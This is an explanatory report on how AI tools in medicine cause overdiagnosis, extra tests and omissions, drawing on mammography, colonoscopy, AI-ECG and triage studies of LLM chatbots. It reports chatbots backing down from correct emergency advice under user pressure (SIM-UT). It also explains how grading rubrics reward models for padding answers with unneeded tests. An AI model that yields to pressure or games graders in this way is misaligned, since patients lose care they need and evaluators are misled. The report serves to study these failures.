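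A person or AI system that misses less on scans will find smaller and fainter abnormalities, and doctors follow up or remove nearly all of them. Screening is also more likely to find slow-growing disease. A tumour that takes ten years to go from barely visible to noticeable can be found at five two-yearly screenings, while one that takes one year can appear and cause symptoms between two screenings. Better detection by either a person or AI therefore tends to add more slow-growing tumours than fast-growing ones.

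### How overdiagnosis is measured

Suppose AI raises the number of cancers found at screening from 5 to 6 per 1,000 women. The extra cancer may be one that would otherwise have been found late, or one that would never have caused harm. The detection rate is the same either way. A low rate of false alarms doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct result.

To tell the difference, researchers have to follow the women and compare them with a similar group screened without AI. The table shows what they should see, depending on what would have happened to the extra cancers without AI.

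| Without AI, the extra cancers would have… | Cancers between screenings | Cancers at the next screening | Advanced cancers and deaths | Total diagnoses after many years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| caused symptoms before the next screening | Fall | No change | May fall | Same in both groups |
| turned up at the next screening | No change | Fall | May fall | Same in both groups |
| never come to light | No change | No change | No change | Stay higher with AI |

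Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, give the earliest evidence, usually within two years. Deaths matter most to patients but take much longer to count. The most direct measure of overdiagnosis is the long-term excess of diagnoses in the group screened with AI. If AI only brings diagnoses forward, the group without AI eventually catches up, so any excess that remains is overdiagnosis. This measure works only while the comparison group is screened without AI, because once AI reads everyone's scans, it will find the harmless cancers in both groups and the excess will shrink.

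### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on breast screening comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The detection rates in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), which also reports that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

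| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity was identical, so AI did not cause more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which had a similar result. With AI, radiologists called back 2.2% of women, compared with 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

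Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

AI found 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Either AI found them at least one screening round early, or they would never have been diagnosed without it. If the detection rates are accurate, AI's added overdiagnosis in this round could be from zero to about 1.2 women per 1,000.

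The rise in sensitivity does not narrow that range. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so finding an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. If AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one reported.

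The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Invasive cancers are more worrying than in-situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules of the breast and may never do so. But a screening programme would find small invasive cancers that have not spread whether it was catching dangerous tumours early or catching slow ones that would have stayed small.

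Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer. AI may still have found more in-situ cancers, because sensitivity for them is high however many a reader finds. In-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few turn up between screenings. Only about 11 of the trial's roughly 175 interval cancers were not invasive.

The interval cancers themselves provide better evidence of benefit. The AI group had fewer that were larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer that were not luminal A, a slow-growing type (43 against 59). If those differences are real, AI caught some dangerous tumours in time. But the numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

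Newer software may detect more cancers without a matching increase in benefit. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already caught at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which surfaced later.

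### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over many years. AI analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor usually removes polyps during the same procedure, so finding more of them leads directly to more treatment.

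*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, draws on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients and a computer simulation covering ten years. The table shows the paper's figures converted to rates per 1,000 people. The first four rows come from the trials and the last three from the simulation.

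| Per 1,000 people | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least one adenoma | 370 | 450 | 80 more |
| Adenomas found | 650 | 870 | 220 more |
| Advanced adenomas found | 120 | 130 | 10 more (from 10 fewer to 20 more) |
| People with a polyp that cannot become cancer | 288 | 340 | 52 more |
| People who need repeat colonoscopies | 265 | 328 | 64 more |
| Bowel cancers | 8.2 | 7.1 | 1.1 fewer (from 3.5 fewer to 1.7 more) |
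| Deaths from bowel cancer | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 fewer (from 1.0 fewer to 1.8 more) |

Advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, make up only about one in twenty of the extra adenomas that AI finds, and AI may not find more of them. The estimate of 52 extra people with a harmless polyp may be too high, because the trials' pooled risk ratio implies about 32. Bleeding and perforation hardly changed. The main burden is that 64 more people per 1,000 need repeat colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

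That ratio depends on the estimate of 1.1 cancers, which no trial has measured. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths. The simulation instead uses an older finding that patients whose doctors find more adenomas later get fewer cancers. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, examined this link in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026). Its clinical experts pointed out that the finding predates AI and probably reflects better technique. Good technique lets a doctor see more of the bowel, which AI cannot do because it only marks what is already on the screen.

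One of NICE's experts also estimated that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. If all 220 extra adenomas were that small, removing them would prevent at most about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 people, a fifth of the simulated benefit. The rest would have to come from removing extra advanced adenomas, but the trials could not confirm that AI finds more of these.

Other assumptions give a much larger benefit. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 US model in which screening starts at 45 and people are followed for life. It estimates 7.9 fewer cancers per 1,000. Part of the difference comes from the longer follow-up, since small adenomas can take more than ten years to become dangerous. But these models are sensitive to their assumptions. Wieszczy (2021) tried four models of adenoma growth and found that the amount of overdiagnosis depended heavily on the assumed growth rates.

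Whether the software is worth using depends largely on how many cancers it prevents. Suppose preventing one bowel cancer is worth three QALYs. If 58 people undergo extra surveillance for each cancer prevented, the gain is about 19 days of full health per person, and most people would probably accept another colonoscopy or two for that. If AI prevents only 0.2 cancers per 1,000, the gain falls to about three and a half days each, and many would refuse.

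Expert panels have disagreed about what to do with this evidence:

- The *BMJ*'s guideline panel, in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), weakly recommended against routine use, because the burdens were likely and the benefits small and uncertain.
- Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European endoscopy society, used the same evidence and weakly recommended the software, by 13 votes to 6. They gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer.
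- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation either way.
- NICE allowed six products for four years while their makers collect evidence. Its analysts put the chance that each was cost-effective at about 50%, using a model that left out the cost of extra surveillance.

For people who go straight to colonoscopy, the *BMJ* panel's caution seems the better position, since the extra surveillance is much more certain than the benefit. The case against AI is weaker for people whose colonoscopy follows a stool test that found blood. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) simulated both groups in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. After stool testing, AI added only 8 people per 1,000 to surveillance, because more than half would have had it anyway. AI prevented an estimated 0.5 cancers per 1,000 in this group, though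 this benefit is also uncertain.

Newer trials suggest that AI adds little where doctors are already good at finding adenomas. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised patients at four Taiwanese hospitals with high detection rates and analysed 1,356 of them. AI found 210 more adenomas per 1,000 colonoscopies, mostly 5 mm or smaller, but did not significantly increase detection of advanced ones. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports another trial, of 1,373 people, in which AI did not increase adenoma detection. It did find sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can also become cancer, in more patients (9.0% against 6.0%). Hsu and colleagues found no such increase in these lesions.

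The Taiwanese trial also shows that the surveillance burden depends partly on the follow-up rules. Under US guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the AI group were due another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the standard group. Under European guidelines, 18.4% of the AI group and 17.9% of the standard group were due one in three years. A health system could therefore avoid some of the extra colonoscopies by changing its follow-up rules for tiny adenomas, while still using the software.

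### Heart tracings that lead to an ultrasound

AI can also prompt a further test instead of a treatment. In low ejection fraction, a weak heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The condition often causes no symptoms at first, but AI can detect signs of it in an ordinary heart tracing done for another reason. Doctors confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

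The EAGLE trial randomised 120 US care teams, who treated 22,641 patients. Teams in the AI group saw an alert when the software flagged an electrocardiogram, which happened for 6% of patients. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19.2% of patients in the AI group had an echocardiogram, compared with 18.2% in the usual-care group. That is about 10 extra scans per 1,000 patients, or two for each extra diagnosis. The scans that AI added therefore led to a diagnosis more often than scans in usual care, which needed about 11 per diagnosis.

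The true number of extra scans may be even lower. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested similar software on 13,631 hospital patients in Taiwan. Diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5% with no increase in echocardiograms. Doctors asked cardiologists to see more of the flagged patients, which may have helped them choose whom to scan. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pooled these two trials with a smaller Nigerian one and found one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. Its confidence interval for echocardiograms, which leaves out the Nigerian trial, implies between zero and about three extra scans per extra diagnosis.

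Most flagged patients who have the scan do not have the condition (only 20% to 34% did in the two larger trials). But the scan is painless and its result is clear, so a false alarm causes some worry and costs money (about $1,800 in Thao and colleagues' analysis), and rarely leads to needless treatment.

It is less certain whether the extra diagnoses help patients. Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths after 30 days, but that is too soon to expect one. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) points out that neither large trial was designed to show a benefit to patients. Thao and colleagues estimate that the screening costs $27,858 per QALY, which is good value by US standards, but they take the benefit of treatment from earlier drug trials. They also count only patients with an ejection fraction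 of 40% or lower, while EAGLE's five extra diagnoses per 1,000 include milder cases, with ejection fractions of up to 50%.

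## When does AI leave out or delay tests that patients need?

AI can also keep patients from tests they need, in three ways. Suppose a man tells his doctor that he has blood in his stool. When the doctor asks an AI system for a plan, it may suggest treatment for haemorrhoids and never propose a colonoscopy. It may propose one but under-triage him, which means judging his problem less urgent than it is, so that he waits weeks for a test he needs within days. Or software that sorts the hospital's requests may rank his so low that other patients keep taking the next slot. (An insurer's AI can also refuse to pay for a test that a doctor has ordered.)

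Billing records do not include tests that nobody ordered, so researchers mostly study omissions using cases where doctors have decided in advance what the patient needs.

### Harm from omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital. They listed possible actions for each one, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic, and specialists rated each action's benefit or harm. A model's plan could do harm by including a bad action or leaving out an important one.

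Across 31 models, omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors but 76.6% of the severe ones. Part of that imbalance comes from the cases themselves, since 63.9% of severe errors would have been omissions even if actions were picked at random. The omissions include missing drugs, advice and follow-up as well as missing tests, but the best models did better than the rest mainly by leaving out fewer diagnostic and follow-up steps.

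Offering every patient only reassurance would have led to 29 severe errors in the 100 cases. The best models made 12 to 15, and the worst made about 40. The average number of recommended actions per case ranged from 5 to 14 across models, and the models that recommended more actions did not make fewer harmful errors.

Models that avoid unnecessary care can also omit care that patients need. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of the 31 models at avoiding actions of doubtful value, but it included every important action in only 28.2% of cases, the lowest share of any model. Safety was highest among models with moderate restraint. Aran and colleagues' prompt for parsimonious plans may therefore have made the plans less safe as well as cheaper.

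Doctors also leave out important actions. Ten internists worked through 30 of the cases with ordinary reference sources but no AI. The average model included every important action in more cases than the internists did, by 15.6 percentage points, but did not differ from them on restraint.

### Stopping the search too early

Doctors are unlikely to order a test for a disease they haven't considered. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Network Open* of how well AI models identify possible diagnoses. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, they gave 21 models 29 published cases, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. The models named the right disease more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but they failed to produce an adequate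 list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

The researchers supplied the next findings regardless of which diseases the model had listed, so a model that had not listed the correct disease still received the results that pointed to it. In a clinic, those results exist only if somebody orders the tests. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if it had to choose the tests itself.

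Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 complicated blood-cancer cases. Each case ran for three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the choice of long-term treatment, and a model could request one piece of information at a time before committing to a diagnosis. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they made an average of 1.8 requests. The results they skipped included genetic tests that guide treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall.

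Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate (R = 0.69), though stronger models may simply be better at both. The measure also counts every available item as worth obtaining, but collecting all of them is not always good medical practice.

Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 were still wrong or only partly right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to habits that mislead inexperienced doctors, such as anchoring on an early idea and settling on a diagnosis too soon. The direct evidence for this explanation is rather thin, as they found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of the 1,008 written explanations they examined. The drop in requests is better established. Together with the routine blood panels that models add to ordinary visits, this drop suggests that models may request too much early on and too little later, when the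 useful test is a specialised one.

### Missed referrals

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, built simulated consultations from 2,428 real general practice records. The model being tested questions a patient played by another LLM. It can examine the patient and order tests, and must finish by treating the patient or referring them to a specialist. Of the 485 patients in the test set, 201 needed a referral according to the records, which two senior physicians had checked.

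| Model | Needed referrals missed | Unneeded referrals | Cost of tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 13.4% | $218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.2% | 27.8% | $253 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 38.4% | $147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8% | 41.5% | $231 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40.3% | 71.8% | $34 |

Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed 70.0% of patients correctly, more than any other model. But it referred 32.8% of the patients who needed a specialist and 27.8% of those who did not, so its referrals depended little on whether patients needed them. Ordering more tests did not prevent missed referrals. Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, ordered $473 of tests per patient and still missed 54.7% of the needed referrals.

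These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because once a model in the simulation commits to a diagnosis, it can treat the patient but not refer them. A real doctor who diagnoses bowel cancer would then refer the patient. The simulation's rules may also explain why models missed so many referrals here but made too many in Aran and colleagues' study. There, a model could add a referral to an open plan alongside other actions, whereas in the simulation a referral ends the consultation.

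### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best-known evidence on under-triage concerns ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched to the public in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. It tested each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four triage levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

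When three physicians had settled on a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. It was right for 93.0% of the patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours. But in 33 of 64 responses about emergency patients (51.6%), it said they could wait 24 to 48 hours. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 64.8% to see a doctor and none to go to the emergency department.

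Some of the chatbot's overcautious advice was in effect a request for a test. When a man described only a sore throat and a slight fever, the chatbot told him to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses, often to check for a streptococcal infection. When the message included a negative streptococcus test and a normal blood count, it told him to stay at home every time.

Including laboratory results could also make the chatbot less likely to direct patients to urgent help they needed. One emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The chatbot sent this patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but in only 11 of 16 when the message included only mildly abnormal laboratory results. For a patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-help banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none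 of the 16 with normal ones.

The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from only two illnesses, ketoacidosis and an asthma attack, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. One of the journal's reviewers raised this in the *Peer Review File*. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and all 128 of the chatbot's responses were correct. Pooling both sets gives a rate of 17%. Neither figure is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the researchers choose. It is better supported that the chatbot recognised classic emergencies and had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look desperately ill.

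An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company argues that people normally use the chatbot in conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions, rather than to get a single verdict on a single message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the evaluation method affected the results. They could not use ChatGPT Health, so they gave six newer models the 60 vignettes without the 16 variations. The table shows how often the models sent the emergency patients straight to the emergency department. The ranges reflect disagreement between the two LLMs that graded the free-form answers.

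| Emergency | Original prompt, one of four letters | Patient's own style, one of four letters | Patient's own style, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 3 to 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 7 to 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
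| Overall under-triage | 17% | 21% | 50% |

The free answers scored worst, but they were better than the score suggests. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders recorded this advice as 24 to 48 hours. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered such advice safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at all.

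So the 51.6% figure is not a reliable general failure rate for chatbots. Still, the advice to "go if your ketones are high" protects only patients who read that far, can test their ketones and act on the result.

### Too much care for mild cases, too little for severe ones

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 527 clear cases, using the same four levels. Like ChatGPT Health, the models often over-triaged mild cases but also under-triaged some emergencies.

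The scale itself produces some of this pattern, because a model can only overestimate urgency at the lowest level and only underestimate it at the highest. A model that always answered "within 24 to 48 hours" would send every mild case to a doctor and leave every emergency to wait. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B chose that level for most cases. But the stronger models also made both kinds of error, and general advice to be more or less cautious would reduce one kind but increase the other.

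When Linzmayer and colleagues let the models answer in conversation instead of picking a triage level, over-triage fell and under-triage rose in all 12 models. For Claude Opus 4.7, over-triage fell from 7.7% to 2.5% and under-triage rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. The models often opened with a mild suggestion, such as calling the doctor, and left the reasons to go to hospital until later. Half of the cases were emergencies, so under-triage would be a smaller share of answers in everyday use, where emergencies are less common. The grading problem that Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe also applies here.

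Newer models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk responses about breathing problems for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These rates are approximate because each is based on 50 responses. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or necessary referrals less often than older models or other physicians did.

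A model's stated confidence would be a useful warning if it fell when the model was wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency, but they also did so in 95.6% of all answers, so the ratings were almost useless for spotting these errors. *ELICITED* (2026), which compares models' triage with the urgency recorded in health records, suggests some improvement. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly under-triaged a patient.

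### Evidence from real users

Vignettes can understate or overstate how well a chatbot performs. Those in the ChatGPT Health study did not allow the chatbot to ask questions, which may have made it look worse than it is. But they also contained a clear, complete account of the illness, which real patients rarely give.

LLMs can be much less accurate when members of the public use them than when they work alone. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which LLMs working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios. The 1,298 members of the public who used the same models identified the right condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes the gap partly to users, who left out information or misread the answers, and partly to the models, which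 focused too narrowly on a single term or responded inconsistently to similar symptoms. The participants worked through scenarios, so the study did not observe patients deciding about their own symptoms.

OpenAI says its chatbot is built for longer conversations, which let a model ask for the information it needs but also let the patient talk it out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of three health chatbots, in South Africa, Kenya and India, with simulated users who pushed back. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but then backed down over several turns. The developers fixed this before releasing the revised safeguards. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but models sometimes judged symptoms one at a time and missed cases where several mild symptoms together pointed to something serious.

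A milder form of the same pressure appeared in the ChatGPT Health study. In borderline cases, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the changes made after such a remark stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

Nobody has measured how often a chatbot's advice delays care in real emergencies. When *Nature Medicine*'s editors asked for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that none were available. One reviewer argued that people in a true emergency would call an ambulance rather than ask a chatbot. That is plausible for a stroke but less so for worsening asthma, because the patient may well be unsure whether it is an emergency. In a KFF survey that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 41% of people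 who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Losing a place in the queue

Ranking software can delay a test without giving anyone wrong advice. Suppose a hospital receives 25 requests for a scan one morning and has 20 slots that day. If it takes them in order of arrival, patients 21 to 25 wait until the next day. If software flags patients 22 and 24 as urgent and moves them to the front, they are scanned that day, and patients 19 and 20 wait in their place. The total number waiting is still five.

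This often does more good than harm. If 30% of flagged patients have an urgent disease and 2% of the patients they displace do, 100 such swaps bring forward the scans of 30 urgent patients and delay those of 2. But the software leaves those two worse off, even though it never flagged them. Patient 19 might have an infection near the spine, which a tool built to look for bleeding in the brain would not recognise. A hospital that checked only the flagged patients would see the shorter waits but miss the harm to the others. False alarms matter more here than in a single patient's care, because each one can also delay another patient's scan.

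The effect is much larger when the shortage persists. With 25 new requests and 20 slots every working day, the backlog grows by five a day and reaches 100 after four weeks. If patients are scanned in order of arrival, a new patient would by then wait about five working days. If the software always picks the 20 highest-ranked people from everyone waiting, urgent patients are scanned almost immediately, but roughly the lowest-ranked fifth never get a scan while the shortage lasts. If the software wrongly places a sick patient in that fifth, the error has the same effect as refusing the scan.

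Moving people up the list the longer they wait would share the delay more evenly, but it would not free any slots. If 5 of the 25 daily requests were for scans that nobody needed, dropping them would free enough slots to stop the backlog from growing. Over-ordering for some patients can therefore delay tests that others need.

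## Why do AI tools order too much or too little?

The same models that add needless blood panels also miss referrals and emergencies, so a general preference for testing can't fully explain their errors. The most likely causes are the penalties attached to each kind of error, the habits of the doctors whose writing the models learned from, how graders score answers, pressure from users, and how health systems pay for care. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

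### Unequal penalties

Suppose an AI system pays a penalty of 1 for ordering a test that a patient does not need, and a penalty of k for missing a disease that the test would have found. If the chance of disease is p, ordering costs (1 − p) on average and not ordering costs p × k. Ordering is therefore the better choice whenever

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the penalties for a missed disease and an unneeded test are equal, the system should order a test only when disease is more likely than not. If the penalty for a miss is 10 times as large, the cut-off probability falls to about 9%, and if it is 100 times as large, to about 1%. If there is no penalty for unneeded tests, the best policy is to order every test for every patient who has any chance of disease.

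A high k can be correct. In the earlier example of a test that is 90% accurate, testing a healthy person lost 0.006 QALY on average, and failing to test a sick person lost 0.449. The right k was therefore about 75, or about 27 after including the test's £250 price.

Using a single k for every disease could make a system order too many tests for some diseases and too few for others. A system with k = 10 treats a missed disease as 10 times as bad as an unneeded test, so it tests patients whose chance of disease is above 9%. If missing a dangerous infection is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded test, a patient with a 2% chance of it should be tested but isn't. If missing a mild condition is only twice as bad, a patient with a 15% chance of it gets a test that isn't worth doing. This might partly explain why chatbots send people with mild conditions to a doctor and tell some people with emergencies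 to wait, though nobody has shown that it does.

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models eight facts about each of 768 women, such as age and glucose level, and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. Anyone can download these models and inspect their internal activity. The dataset recorded which women developed diabetes within five years. When the prompt did not mention penalties, all four models leaned heavily towards "high".

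| Model | Labelled high among women who developed diabetes | Labelled high among women who did not | Implied k (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 72% | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 62% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% | 5 |

The penalties in the last column are estimates based on the results of Liu and colleagues, who did not calculate them. The estimates assume that risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for women who developed diabetes and women who did not. They also assume that a woman who developed diabetes has a higher score than one who did not 83% of the time, which is about how well the researchers could recover risk from the models' internal activity. These curves reproduce the models' detection rates to within four percentage points. About 35% of the women in this dataset developed diabetes, so at Llama 70B's cut-off,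 catching one more case means about five more false alarms. That cut-off is best only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

Penalties of 5 to 10 are not extreme, and the models may not be penalising misses more heavily at all. A model that overestimates everyone's risk, as the doctors in Morgan and colleagues' survey did, would give the same answers even if it treated misses as no worse than false alarms. The models were also asked to label risk, not to order tests. The study is good evidence that these models lean towards false alarms by default, but weak evidence about how strongly they would do so when ordering a scan.

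The researchers also told the models outright that the penalty for a miss was up to 20 times the penalty for a false alarm, or the reverse, and worded this in three ways. Raising the penalty for a miss should produce more "high" labels, and raising the penalty for a false alarm should produce fewer. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed this test. Both involved larger models and the original wording, and those models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. In most of the failures, a larger penalty shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to.

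A simple classifier could predict from the models' internal activity both how risky a patient was and which error the models had been told was worse. The second prediction is trivial, since the two prompts contain different words. But this information did not reliably affect the models' answers. The four models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may well do better.

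### Habits learned from doctors

LLMs learn medicine largely from what doctors and researchers have written, and Liu and colleagues note that clinicians usually regard a missed disease as worse than a false alarm. Ganguli and colleagues found that some clinicians also order follow-up tests because they fear a lawsuit. A model that learned from their notes could copy this habit even though it has no fear of being sued.

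Imitating what doctors do can't be the full explanation, however. A model that simply copied doctors would order about as many tests as they do, but in Aran and colleagues' study, the tests in the AI plans cost two and a half times as much as the doctors' tests. For imitation to explain the difference, the medical writing that models learn from would have to describe more testing than doctors usually do. That is plausible, because textbooks list every test a doctor might order for a symptom, and journals publish the puzzling cases in which doctors ordered most of those tests. Doctors also often don't record a decision to leave a test out.

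A model that learns from doctors' records could also learn to order too few tests. Zayed and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that doctors under-use laboratory tests more often than they over-use them, and the model could copy this under-use, including any that affects particular groups of patients.

To separate this cause from the others, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on records from hospitals that order many tests and others on records from hospitals that order few, and then compare what the models order. Ariel's observation that models err where doctors hesitate is consistent with this theory, but models could also err in those cases because the right answer is less clear.

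### Graders that reward complete answers

Developers improve models by scoring their answers, and a model loses no points for anything the scoring leaves out. HealthBench, a public test that OpenAI released in 2025, shows how this can affect medical advice. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, and each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. An LLM checks which criteria an answer meets. The answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

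Suppose the criteria for a patient with palpitations give 7 points for recommending a heart tracing and do not mention vitamin D. An answer that recommends the tracing gets 7 points whether or not it also recommends a vitamin D test, so the unneeded test has a penalty of zero in the formula.

HealthBench has criteria that deduct points, and some of its conversations test whether a model sends people to emergency care when they don't need it. It can therefore penalize unnecessary care that a physician foresaw. But physicians can list the few tests a patient needs much more easily than all the unnecessary ones a hospital offers.

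A model that is unsure what a grader wants should add the test. If a test has a 10% chance of earning 5 points and a 2% chance of losing 5, including it gains 0.4 points on average. If the reward and the deduction are the same size, leaving the test out scores better on average only when a deduction is more likely than a reward. A rubric could instead deduct 1 point for each test that nobody listed. If each needed test earned 5 points, the model should then include a test only when the chance that the patient needs it is above 1/6, or about 17%.

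The arithmetic creates this incentive, but its effect on real models is harder to establish. HealthBench shapes a model only if the developer trains on it or something similar, or picks the version that scores best. The idea does fit well with Aran and colleagues' finding that most of the extra cost disappeared when they asked for parsimonious but safe plans. One would expect this if the models could identify marginal tests but had been trained with no penalty for including them. Training two copies of a model, one with a deduction for unlisted tests and one without, would be a much better check.

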